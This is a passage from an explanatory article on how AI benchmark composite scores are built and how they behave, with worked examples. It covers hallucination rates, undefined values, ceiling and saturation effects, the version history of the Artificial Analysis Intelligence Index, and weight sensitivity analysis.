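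The model with the highest success rate over all 58 tasks (87.4%) ranked tenth on this score over the 14 tasks that the researchers set aside for validation. The difference in tasks may explain part of its lower rank. But on those 14 tasks, two models with the same 88.1% success rate differed by 11 points in efficiency on successful attempts.

The penalty for tool calls is less convincing than the penalty for messages. In 22 pairs of conversations that differed only in tool calls, people preferred the one with fewer calls in 11 pairs and the one with more in the other 11. An extra call may waste time or check something the user cares about, and counting calls doesn't distinguish the two.

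The two approaches can give very different results for robot policies. *PRM-as-a-Judge* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a model to estimate from video how far a robot had got with its task. Its measure of path efficiency divides the robot's net progress by its total movement, forwards and backwards, then multiplies the result by the robot's final progress. A robot that gets 80% of the way, slips back to 40% and then finishes has moved 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.8 for a net gain of 1, so it scores 0.56.

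They ran five policies 50 times each on a task in which a simulated robot hands over a microphone. Two of the five show the contrast:

| Policy | Runs completed | Path efficiency, completed runs only | Path efficiency, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP | 44% | 94.9 | 66.0 |
| π0 | 98% | 88.4 | 88.1 |

DP has the highest average of the five on successful runs but the lowest over all runs. Ji and colleagues describe this as a "narrow success regime", in which DP works smoothly unless something goes wrong, and then rarely recovers. Its 22 completed runs may also have had easier starting positions. Comparing DP with π0 on the same positions would test this. DP's average over all runs includes partial credit for failures, and would be about 42 without it.

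### The hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, asked 36 models 6,000 short factual questions without access to tools. The instructions told the models to answer only if confident, because declining was better than being wrong. A grading model classified each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The hallucination rate is

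incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, which is different from the share of its answers that are wrong. Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, so it was wrong on 26% of the remaining 84%, or about 22% of all questions. Leaving aside partly correct answers, about 58% of its answers were wrong. Grok 4 had a much higher hallucination rate, 64%, but because its accuracy was 39%, only about half of its answers were wrong.

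Benchmarks measure hallucination because accuracy alone rewards guessing. A guess might be right, and a wrong answer scores no lower than declining to answer. Jackson and colleagues, citing earlier work by Kalai and others, argue that such scoring encourages models to answer confidently when they are unsure. A wrong answer can mislead the user, whereas "I don't know" gives the user a reason to look elsewhere.

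If a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses p points, a model gains on average by answering only if its chance of being right is above p/(1 + p). With no penalty it should always guess. With a penalty of 1 it should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 3, more than 75%. Jackson and colleagues use a penalty of 1 in their main score, the Omniscience Index:

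100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth, because only three models scored above 0. In practice, every model attempted at least 42% of the questions.

The firm's overall Intelligence Index uses a different formula. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, AA-Omniscience contributes 15 of the index's 100 points, 10 for accuracy and 5 for 1 minus the hallucination rate. Two invented models with 1,000 questions each show the effect, using the 2025 definition of the rate:

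| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Points out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 600 | 300 | 100 | 300/400 = 75% | 10 × 0.60 + 5 × 0.25 = 7.25 |
| Y | 300 | 70 | 630 | 70/700 = 10% | 10 × 0.30 + 5 × 0.90 = 7.50 |

Y leads on the composite score although it answers half as many questions correctly as X. The composite gives accuracy twice the weight of avoiding hallucination, and X would lead if that ratio were above about 2.17. On the Omniscience Index, X leads by 30 to 23.

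Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. X gives 300 more right answers than Y and 230 more wrong ones, so Y is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a right one does good. Someone who can check answers easily might prefer X, while someone who would act on them without checking might prefer Y. A model that declined every question would get 5 of the 15 points, and few users would think it deserved them.

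The conditional denominator can also make a model lose points when it improves, a problem unrelated to anyone's priorities. Suppose a third model gets 800 questions right and 100 wrong and declines 100. It gets 8 points for accuracy and 2.5 for its hallucination rate of 50%, a total of 10.5. An improved version also answers the 100 declined questions correctly. Its accuracy rises to 90%, which earns 9 points, but its hallucination rate rises to 100%, which earns none, because only the 100 wrong answers remain in the denominator. Its total falls to 9, even though it gives no more wrong answers than before.

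Replacing refusals with right answers can lower the score in this way only once accuracy is above 50%. The most accurate models in the 2025 paper reached 39%, but a better model could be affected. When accuracy is close to 100%, a single response can change the hallucination rate drastically. The current version of the test has 3,000 questions. A model that gets 2,999 right and one wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%. If it declines that last question instead, the rate is 0%, so that one question changes the overall index by 5 points. A model that gets everything right has no hallucination rate, because the formula divides zero by zero.

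Dividing wrong answers by all questions would avoid these problems. The improved version of the third model would then rise from 12.5 points to 13.5. X would also rank ahead of Y, by 9.5 to 7.65, with the same weights of 10 and 5. But the measure would then depend partly on how much a model knows, which a separate hallucination component is meant to exclude.

### When a session yields too little data

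*CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had four models take part in ten psychology experiments through a web browser, ten times each. Its composite score gives 15% of the weight to completing the experiment, 35% to accuracy and 50% to "signatures", patterns that people reliably show in these experiments. A signature can be tested only if the session produced suitable data, and 32% of the tests could not be run.

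Most of these gaps arose because a session ended early or the agent gave the same response throughout. Giving the same response can be a sensible strategy. In one experiment, the agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with an opponent that copies the agent's previous move. The test for reciprocity compares the agent's choices after the opponent cooperated with its choices after the opponent defected. An agent that always cooperates never faces a defection, so the test can't be computed.

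Fernandez and colleagues call a session measurable if at least half of the signatures, by weight, can be tested. They report averages over all sessions and over measurable sessions only.

| Model | All 100 sessions | Measurable sessions only | Number measurable |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-3-flash-preview | 58.6 | 58.7 | 96 |
| kimi-k2.5 | 44.2 | 50.7 | 76 |
| gpt-5.4-nano | 36.1 | 45.7 | 63 |
| qwen3-vl-235b-instruct | 26.4 | 48.3 | 41 |

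The first two places stay the same, but the third and fourth swap. Kimi's lead over the next model shrinks from 8.1 points to 2.4. Qwen gains the most because 59 of its sessions drop out.

The leaderboard uses all sessions, which suits readers who want to know what happens when a model attempts an experiment. The agent was usually responsible for an incomplete session. Of the 233 sessions that failed at least one completion check, 191 ended because the agent declared the experiment finished too soon, and 30 ran out of time. A psychologist studying whether models behave like people would learn more from the measurable sessions, although these may come disproportionately from experiments that were easy for the model to operate.

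Counting every session also penalises an early exit more than the 15% weight on completion suggests. A session that ends before any signature is testable gets 0 on the signature component, which is half the composite, and also loses points for not finishing. But if only one signature is testable and the agent shows it, the session gets full marks on that component.

### What to enter for an undefined value

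Most conventions for undefined values amount to choosing a number to fill the gap. If a metric averages m over the cases where it exists, has coverage c and gets the value d everywhere else, then

overall average = c × m + (1 − c) × d

Leaving out the undefined cases is the same as setting d equal to m, so it assumes that a system would have done as well on those cases as on the others. The table applies several conventions to the error-free runs of the three invented policies, using the coverage assumed above and weights of 0.6 on progress, 0.2 on cost efficiency and 0.2 on recovery.

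| Recovery value for a run without an error | Thorough | Balanced | Frugal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the run out | 0.732 | 0.704 | 0.616 |
| 1 | 0.738 | 0.708 | 0.618 |
| 0.97, the average of the three recovery rates | 0.734 | 0.704 | 0.615 |
| 0 | 0.578 | 0.588 | 0.538 |

Entering 0 for an undefined score penalises Thorough for making fewer errors, which puts Balanced first. Entering 1 makes sense here, since a run without an error is at least as good as a run that recovers from one, but it would also give full marks to Idle, the do-nothing policy. Entering the average of the other systems helps a system that would have scored below average, and that average changes when new systems join.

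The right value therefore depends on why the metric is undefined. When an agent quits or crashes, 0 is usually appropriate. Fernandez and colleagues give a crashed experiment 0, because leaving it out would reward a model for abandoning the tasks it does poorly on. Artificial Analysis likewise gives 0 to tasks that end in an error on one of its workflow tests, and on another it always divides by the planned 500 attempts. A fault in the connection to a model does not reflect the model's ability, so Artificial Analysis retries failed requests up to 30 times and withholds results affected by persistent faults.

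Some components are undefined for an entire task. Two of the ten CogArena experiments have no accuracy score because they record preferences, which have no correct answer. For those experiments, Fernandez and colleagues divide the missing weight between the other two components in proportion to their original weights, which raises the share of the signatures from 50% to 77%. The same reweighting applies to every model, unlike in NAVSIM, where the comfort term can be absent for one planner and present for another.

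When only some systems are missing a component score, averaging the available scores can decide the ranking. *RoboAware* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares robot policies by their mean success rate over up to ten groups of tasks. FastWAM averages 14.2% over all ten. π0.5 averages 9.8% over nine, because it can't control the two-armed robot in the tenth, RoboTwin. FastWAM's lead comes entirely from RoboTwin, where it scored 81.9%. On the nine groups that both policies attempted, π0.5 leads by 9.8% to 6.7%.

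For someone with a two-armed robot, the missing result on the tenth group, RoboTwin, counts as 0, which lowers π0.5's overall score to 8.8%. For someone with a one-armed robot, that group is irrelevant and π0.5 is better than FastWAM. If π0.5 had merely not been tested on RoboTwin, it would need a success rate of 53.9% there to tie FastWAM overall, but it scored no higher than 38% on any of the other nine groups.

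## Detecting and handling ceiling effects

A component can have a value for every system and still be of little use for distinguishing them. In the invented comparison, for example, the recovery rates run only from 96% to 98%. This ceiling effect follows from how success rates depend on ability, and because of it, a component with most of the weight can have little influence on the ranking.

### Why differences shrink near the top

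Suppose a policy's chance of completing a task depends on its ability θ and the task's difficulty b as follows:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

This logistic curve comes from item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's ability and the difficulty of questions from right and wrong answers. The curve is steep where ability and difficulty are about equal, and almost flat where a policy is much better than the task requires. In each row of the table, one policy is one unit better than the other.

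| Ability minus difficulty | Weaker policy | Stronger policy | Gap in points | Tasks needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 50.0% | 73.1% | 23.1 | 32 |
| 1 and 2 | 73.1% | 88.1% | 15.0 | 52 |
| 2 and 3 | 88.1% | 95.3% | 7.2 | 112 |
| 3 and 4 | 95.3% | 98.2% | 2.9 | 279 |

The last column is the number of tasks each policy has to attempt before the expected gap reaches 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance:

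n = 1.96² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Random error also shrinks near the top, because nearly every attempt succeeds, but it shrinks less than the gap. Between the first row and the last, the gap falls to about an eighth, while the standard error for a given number of tasks falls only to about three eighths. Detecting the same difference in ability therefore takes almost nine times as many tasks.

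The curve is symmetrical, so tasks that are far too hard cause the same problem at the bottom of the scale. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) uses this idea to define benchmark validity. In its model, a question separates the best current AI systems most clearly when its difficulty is close to their ability.

### A large weight with little influence

Suppose the designer gives the three invented policies tasks that are three units easier on the logistic scale, but the policies' costs and recovery rates stay the same. The composite scores below use the first designer's weights, 0.6 on progress and 0.2 on each of the other two components.

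| Policy | Progress, original tasks | Progress, easier tasks | Composite, original tasks | Composite, easier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.80 | 0.988 | 0.732 | 0.845 |
| Balanced | 0.65 | 0.974 | 0.704 | 0.898 |
| Frugal | 0.40 | 0.931 | 0.616 | 0.934 |

The order reverses although the weights haven't changed. Progress still has a nominal weight of 60%, but it now separates the best and worst policies by only 0.034 points of composite score. Cost efficiency separates them by 0.12, so it decides the ranking.

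Whether that is a fault depends on the user's work. Frugal is probably the better choice for someone whose tasks are as easy as these, since it completes 93% of the work for $1. But the score would mislead someone with harder tasks, because it no longer reflects Thorough's advantage on difficult work.

### What else can make scores bunch together

Tasks that are too easy are only one reason for similar scores, and the remedy depends on the cause.

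| Cause | How it shows | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks too easy | Many systems score near the maximum | Try harder tasks of the same kind |
| Errors in the answer key | Leaders level off below 100% and miss the same questions | Have experts review those questions |
| Coarse score grid | Ties occur at any level | Look at unrounded scores or add tasks |
| Clamping | Ties occur exactly at the limit | Compare the raw values |
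| Equal systems | Scores agree at every level of difficulty | Collect enough data to rule out a gap that matters |

If 4% of the answers in the key are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly scores about 96%. A system with a higher score has probably learned some of the errors. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) fits an item response model to the answers of many AI models to flag questions where the key is probably wrong. Faulty grading can also cause a plateau in agent benchmarks. OpenAI found that many of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed had tests that rejected working solutions.

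It is difficult to show that Thorough and Frugal have equal recovery rates. With 100 errors each, the gap between them could be chance, but it could also reflect a real difference of up to about 7 points.

### Three checks for a ceiling

An evaluator can start by counting the systems near the maximum. On NAVSIM's comfort test, for example, 19 of 24 entries scored exactly 100.

Frequent ties on individual tasks can also indicate a ceiling effect. If two policies each succeed on 50% of tasks, independently of each other, they get the same result on half the tasks on average. If each succeeds on 95%, they get the same result on 90.5%, which leaves fewer than ten tasks out of 100 that help distinguish them.

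The third check compares the range of scores among the leaders with the measurement error. It can show that a benchmark separates the leaders poorly even when their scores are well below the maximum. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 scientific tasks, Artificial Analysis reported 63% for GPT-6 Astra and 59% for Claude Opus 5.5. With three attempts per task, the standard error of that difference is at least 4.8 points, so the 4-point gap could easily be chance. Adding more tasks would help separate the two models, though making the tasks harder wouldn't help much.

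### "When AI Benchmarks Plateau"

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) applied the third check to 60 text-based benchmarks. It defines a benchmark as saturated if the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are near the highest the benchmark allows in practice. If only the first condition holds, the benchmark is stagnated. The definition leaves out human-level performance because models can pass that level and still differ.

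To select the benchmarks, they went through 61 reports by major AI developers from 2022 to 2025, added widely cited papers and filled gaps for particular types of benchmark. Twenty-three researchers recorded 14 properties of each benchmark, such as its age, size and language. The saturation index compares the best score s₁ with the fifth best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √{[s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n}

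saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 if the top five models tie and approaches 0 as their scores spread out. The ordinary standard error divides by n, the number of questions, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n so that a few huge benchmarks don't dominate the results. A test with 10,000 questions therefore counts as if it had 100.

Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks had a saturation index of at least 0.7, the threshold for high saturation, and 14 of those reached 0.9. Neither hiding the test questions nor asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice made a measurable difference to saturation. Multilingual benchmarks looked less saturated, but they were also newer. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age.

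The count of 29 depends heavily on the use of √n. Consider two invented benchmarks with 1,000 questions each:

| Best and fifth-best scores | Index with √n | Index with n |
|---|---|---|
| 95% and 92% | 0.79 | 0.0006 |
| 33% and 30% | 0.94 | 0.12 |

The first benchmark goes from highly saturated to barely saturated. When Akhtar and colleagues switched from √n to n, only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation class, out of five. The order of the benchmarks was much more stable, with a rank correlation of 0.92, so the study is better evidence for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

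The second row also shows that the index doesn't distinguish saturation from stagnation. It treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so a hard test on which all models do badly can come out as more saturated than an easy one. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this and don't take clustered scores to mean that a task is solved.

They name age and test size as the most consistent predictors of saturation, but the share of saturated benchmarks rose only from 42.9% among those under two years old to 54.5% among those over five, and this trend wasn't statistically significant. Part of the effect of size comes from the formula, since a larger test has a smaller standard error, which lowers the index. The sample also had only four private benchmarks, too few to show that keeping a benchmark private doesn't help.

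### Harder tasks and stricter scoring

Once a component has hit its ceiling, the most direct remedy is to add harder tasks, because rescaling the old results can't provide new information. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) simulated a test and raised the average ability of the people taking it until a quarter of them had perfect scores. Among the top fifth, the number of distinct ability estimates fell from 369 to about 43 on two different scales. People with identical answers get identical estimates on any scale.

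New tasks make scores harder to compare over time, because evaluators have to rerun old systems on them or give up comparing old scores with new ones. The tasks can also be so hard that scores cluster near the bottom of the scale instead of the top. On Terminal-Bench-Science, most of the open-weights models (those whose parameters anyone can download) scored under 10%.

Removing easy questions widens the gaps between models' scores without adding information. CritPt v2 is a set of 70 research-level physics questions. Seven leading models solved 30 of them in all five attempts, so Artificial Analysis scores models on the other 40. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 on those by 72% to 61%. If both always solved the 30 removed questions, they would score 84% and 78% on the full set. Removing the questions therefore multiplies the gap by 70/40, or 1.75, which has the same effect on a composite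 as multiplying the component's weight by 1.75.

Questions that the leading models always solve may still separate weaker models, and comparing the solutions can separate strong ones too. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) does this with pairwise judging on questions that the three strongest reference models of each half-year solved at the first attempt. The method's advantage shrank when more models, up to eight, had to solve a question for it to qualify, partly because this removes questions on which the correct solutions of strong and weak models differ most visibly.

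Partial credit, another common suggestion, mainly helps near the bottom of the scale. It distinguishes an agent that nearly finished from one that never started, but two agents that both finish still tie. Near a ceiling, designers sometimes do the opposite and require perfection. GDP.pdf, which tests reasoning over long documents, has 100 tasks with about 13 criteria each and gives credit only if an answer meets all of them. Suppose two models meet 95% and 98% of the criteria, and that meeting one criterion is independent of meeting the others. The models would then pass 51% and 77% of the tasks, so the gap would grow from 3 points to 26. But random error would grow roughly in proportion, leaving the gap at about four standard errors under both rules. The stricter rule makes sense if a partly correct answer is useless, but it doesn't make the test more sensitive.

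### Log-odds and item-response scales

Converting a success rate p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), undoes the compression of the logistic curve. On this scale, 95.3% and 98.2% are one unit apart, as are 50% and 73.1%. Log-odds can be a fairer basis for a composite if equal steps in ability matter equally, though a user who pays for completed tasks may prefer the original percentages.

Near the ceiling, log-odds magnify noise as well as real differences. On 100 tasks, going from 50 successes to 51 adds 0.04 to the log-odds, while going from 98 to 99 adds 0.70. A perfect score has infinite log-odds, so the analyst has to choose a substitute value, and that choice can determine which system ranks first. Log-odds scores also aren't comparable with published percentages until the analyst converts those too.

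A full item response model can connect tests of different difficulty if some systems have taken both, so it is the best of these remedies for comparing systems over time. Artificial Analysis launched a Progress Index of this kind in October 2026 alongside its main index, and Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the new index as an estimate of general capability across the firm's tests. However, a single ability scale assumes that the tests measure much the same thing. The fit of the model also usually determines how much each test counts, so a user can't simply give more weight to coding.

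### Selecting tasks of middling difficulty

An evaluator can also concentrate on the tasks that separate systems best. In the logistic model, one attempt at a task gives p(1 − p) of information about ability, where p is the success rate. This peaks at a success rate of 50% and falls to half its peak at about 15% and 85%.

In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) tested a simple rule based on this, which keeps only tasks that 30–70% of earlier attempts solved. The data covered eight agent benchmarks, including one with results for 101 agents. The rule cut the number of tasks by 44–70% and preserved the rankings well. Across the tests, the best selection methods gave rankings that correlated at 0.90 to 0.96 with those from the full benchmarks. Predictions of the actual scores were much less reliable, explaining only 54% of the variance in one test, so a score on the reduced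 set can't replace a score on the full one.

The rule doesn't work everywhere. SciCode had only four tasks in the middle band, so Ndzomga left it out of the main results.

This rule has a further limitation for handling ceiling effects because its pass rates come from all earlier agents, not from the leaders. If half of all agents solve a task, an agent three units better would solve it 95% of the time. To separate the leaders, an evaluator should compute pass rates among them, and will probably need to keep the hardest tasks, which this rule discards. The middle band also moves as agents improve, so the tasks will become too easy unless the evaluator changes them.

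### Comparing trajectories

Two successful runs can differ in how quickly they succeeded. *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (Diaz, 2026) uses this difference to break ties. Its most conservative method ranks an agent that succeeded above one that didn't, and if both succeeded, it ranks the one that took fewer steps higher. If neither succeeded, it compares how much of the task each completed and how soon. Two other methods compare the agents' speed, one at every level of progress and the other between successive subgoals.

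Diaz applied the methods to five families of benchmarks, with between 12 and 54 models in each. When he compared pairs of agents task by task on success alone, about 75% of the comparisons were ties. Using partial credit reduced the share of ties to 50%, and comparing trajectories reduced it to about 35%. The resulting rankings were also more stable when he resampled the tasks. He concludes that apparent saturation can come from the choice of measure as well as from easy tasks.

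But breaking ties by speed changes what the benchmark measures. In one of Diaz's examples, agent A solves all five tasks and agent B solves four. B is one step faster on each of those four, so it wins the comparison by four tasks to one. He presents this as a case where separate averages hide B's speed. But the comparison counts saving one step as much as solving a task the other agent failed, and a user who needs all five tasks done would still choose A. If the composite already includes cost, speed may also count twice.

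Results are harder to compare for two reasons. Evaluators need step-by-step records of older systems, which many leaderboards don't keep. The final ratings also depend on which systems are in the pool, because they come from pairwise comparisons.

### Dropping the component

If all systems have the same score on a component, dropping it can't change their order, but it can make new scores incomparable with old ones. If StoreBench dropped continuity, on which all its models tied, and rescaled the other weights to add up to 1, the best model's score would fall from 0.700 to 0.667.

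A saturated component may still be worth measuring. A safety test that all current systems pass can catch a future system that fails it, so the designer might make the test a pass/fail requirement or report it separately. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench, a test of following instructions, from its index because of saturation but continued to run it on new models.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

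The Intelligence Index has used most of these remedies, and its history shows how they affect a published ranking. The table lists the main changes from the version history in Artificial Analysis' methodology. Category weights appear in this order: knowledge work (called "agents" before version 5), coding, science and general.

| Version | Tests removed | Tests added or upgraded | Category weights (%) | Leaders |
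|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0, September 2025 | None | Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom, MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench | No categories | Gemini 3 Pro 73, GPT-5.2 73, Claude Opus 4.5 70 (late 2025) |
| 4.0, January 2026 | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt | 25/25/25/25 | GPT-5.2 50, Claude Opus 4.5 49, Gemini 3 Pro 48 |
| 4.1, June 2026 | IFBench | New versions of three agent tests | 34/24/24/18 | Claude Fable 5 60, Claude Opus 4.8 56, GPT-5.5 55 |
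| 4.2, September 2026 | GPQA Diamond | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf | 30/20/20/30 | Claude Fable 5.1, then GPT-6 Astra |
| 4.3, September 2026 | τ³-Banking | AutomationBench-AA, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 30/20/20/30 | Claude Fable 5.1 53, GPT-6 Astra 53, Claude Opus 5 51 |
| 5.0, October 2026 | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond, new versions of CritPt and AA-Omniscience | 25/25/25/25 | Claude Opus 5.5 58, GPT-6 Astra 57, GPT-6.1 Sol 55 |
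| 5.0.1, November 2026 | None | CritPt regraded | 25/25/25/25 | Claude Fable 5.2, then GPT-6.2 Astra |

The top score fell from 73 to 50 at version 4.0 because of the harder tests and new weights, since the models were the same. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked* describes the new results as less saturated. The new version left more room for future models, but it didn't separate the leaders any better. The top three were 3 points apart before and 2 points apart afterward.

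Version 5 did more to separate lower-ranked models. The best open-weights model was 3 points behind the leader on version 4.3 and 12 points behind on version 5.

AA-Briefcase, which tests office work and makes up 15% of the index, uses Elo ratings, which have no fixed maximum. The index converts a rating to a score with (Elo − 500)/2000 and clamps the result between 0 and 1. The leading rating in October was 1812, which gives 0.656, so no model had reached the upper limit of 2500. A lead of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 points to the index. Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating when the model is added, which keeps old scores stable, but says it may change the conversion as models improve.

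### Why the leader changed

Most changes of leader came from new models. Under version 4.0, Claude Opus 4.6 and later GPT-5.5 each took first place on release. Claude Fable 5.1 took first place on release under version 4.1.1, and Claude Fable 5.2 led in November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

The move to version 4.0 broke the tie between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and Claude Opus 4.5 overtook Gemini. No new model was involved, but the tests and weights changed together, so we can't tell from the final scores how much each contributed.

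Version 4.3 is the clearest case because it replaced one test and upgraded another but kept every weight the same. Fable 5.1's lead over GPT-6 Astra became a tie at 53, so the cause must be the tests or how the firm ran them, which includes a new scaffold for Terminal-Bench. At version 5.0, Astra moved ahead of Fable 5.1, but both the tests and the weights had changed again. Claude Opus 5.5, which wasn't among the leaders listed at the launch of version 4.3, took first place.

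No change of leader can be attributed to weights alone, but weights did affect the lower ranks. For example, on September 3, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put Astra level with GPT-5.6 Sol at 61, behind Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. On September 4, under version 4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Astra second overall and 4 points ahead of Sol.

The published differences between Astra and Sol allow a rough split of that gain, assuming both Elo-based tests used the current 2,000-point range. The two new tests, AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, account for about 1.1 points. New weights on existing tests account for another 1.0, mostly because the index increased the weight on avoiding hallucination, where Astra was much better, and halved the weight on GDPval-AA, where it was worse. The other 2 points or so would have to come from rounding and the remaining tests.

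Even a change of grader can noticeably change an individual model's score. In version 4.1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the models that grade three of the tests and updated a fourth. Most scores moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points.

### How quickly a new test fills up

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which an agent has to work out the rules and the goal itself. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that leading AI models scored under 1%, while people could solve every game.

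Later scores depend on the setup. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports a score of 62.7% on its standard setup, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports 99.9% for the same model with OpenAI's setup. In July, OpenAI had already tripled an earlier model's score by retaining the model's reasoning between steps and condensing long histories. Zvi Mowshowitz gives the standard-setup scores for November's models in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

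| Model | Standard setup | OpenAI's setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 79% | Not applicable |

With OpenAI's setup, scores reached the test's ceiling about six months after launch, so results from that setup can no longer show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor. The standard setup shows a gap of 7.6 points between them. ARC Prize also runs a competition for open-source systems that work offline. The winner scored 72.56%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). In the parallel competition on the older ARC-AGI-2, the winning score rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year.

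A designer who adds a test like this to a composite should therefore expect to replace it, perhaps within a year. Akhtar and colleagues recommend deciding in advance when to revise or retire a benchmark. The designer could also run the old and new tests on the same models for one release, and publish both rankings with the old weights before changing any weights.

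## Testing whether the ranking survives other choices

Publishing an old and a new ranking side by side tests one change to a composite score. The designer could reasonably have made many other choices differently, and can test most of them without running any system again. A systematic way to do this comes from work on country indices. In *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment of composite indicators* (2005), Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola, of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, treated the choices behind an index as uncertain inputs. They varied these inputs, measured how far the ranking moved, and identified which inputs were responsible. Their example was the Technology Achievement Index, for which the 21 panel members mentioned earlier proposed such different weights.

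For an AI benchmark, it makes sense to start with the checks that need only arithmetic and to simulate afterwards.

### Break-even weights

The designer first compares each pair of systems on every component. If one system scores at least as high as the other on every component and higher on at least one, no positive weights can reverse their order, so the pair can be set aside. For each remaining pair, the designer can calculate the exact weights at which the order changes.

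Suppose system A leads system B by d₁ on one component and by d₂ on another, where a negative number means that A is behind. The two components share a total weight T, and the other components, whose weights stay fixed, add C to A's lead. If the first component has weight w, then

A's lead = w × d₁ + (T − w) × d₂ + C

and the break-even weight, at which the lead is zero, is

w* = −(T × d₂ + C) / (d₁ − d₂)

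If w* falls below 0 or above T, moving weight between these two components can't reverse the pair.

If recovery keeps its weight of 0.2 in the invented comparison, progress and cost efficiency share the remaining 0.8. Balanced leads Frugal by 0.25 on progress but trails it by 0.30 on cost efficiency and 0.01 on recovery, where the weighted difference is 0.002. The two systems tie when the weight on progress is (0.8 × 0.30 + 0.002)/(0.25 + 0.30), or 0.44. The same calculation gives a break-even weight of 0.484 for Thorough against Frugal and 0.538 for Thorough against Balanced.

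| Weight on progress | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.44 | Frugal | Balanced | Thorough |
| 0.44 to 0.484 | Balanced | Frugal | Thorough |
| 0.484 to 0.538 | Balanced | Thorough | Frugal |
| Above 0.538 | Thorough | Balanced | Frugal |

Thorough loses first place if the first designer's weight of 0.6 falls by only 0.062, while Frugal keeps it until the second designer's weight of 0.2 rises by 0.24, so the second designer's winner is much more secure. In dollar terms, the winner changes at about $12 and again at about $20.50 per finished task, close to the $12 and $20 found earlier for net value, which left out recovery.

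In StoreBench, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol are the only two models that can change places. Gemini leads by 0.042 on business results and trails by 0.080 on reliability. If continuity keeps its weight of 0.1, the other two components share 0.9, and the models tie when business has a weight of 0.9 × 0.080/0.122, or 0.59. Gemini leads above that weight, including at the published 0.7. Raghuvanshi and colleagues found the swap by trying a weight of 0.5, but the tie point also shows that Gemini would lead at 0.6 and trail at 0.55. The human experts and DeepSeek-V4-Pro tie at a business weight of 0.77, so the humans keep their narrow lead unless that weight rises from 0.7 to above 0.77.

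### Drawing weights at random

A break-even weight covers one trade-off at a time. When all the weights are undecided, the designer can draw thousands of sets of weights at random, compute the ranking for each, and count how often each system comes first.

The usual source of random weights is the Dirichlet distribution, which produces positive numbers that add up to 1. In its simplest form it has one setting, the concentration α. The density at any set of weights is proportional to

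w₁^(α−1) × w₂^(α−1) × … × wₙ^(α−1)

With α = 1, every possible set of weights is equally likely. A higher α concentrates the draws around equal weights, and an α below 1 favors lopsided sets in which one or two components get nearly everything. The weight on each of n components averages 1/n, with a standard deviation of

√[(1/n)(1 − 1/n) / (nα + 1)]

With α = 1, Frugal comes first in about 56% of the possible weightings of the invented table, Thorough in 31% and Balanced in 12%. Balanced wins least often but can never come last, because any weights that rank Thorough above Balanced also rank Balanced above Frugal, so someone choosing a policy for users with very different needs might prefer it. Counting only wins would miss this, so it is better to record how often each system takes each place.

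A designer with definite views about the weights can centre the draws on them by giving each component a setting equal to its nominal weight times a constant k. A larger k keeps the draws closer to those weights. With the first designer's weights and k = 50, the weight on progress has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, and Balanced overtakes Thorough in about 13% of draws.

### Six tests that behave like two

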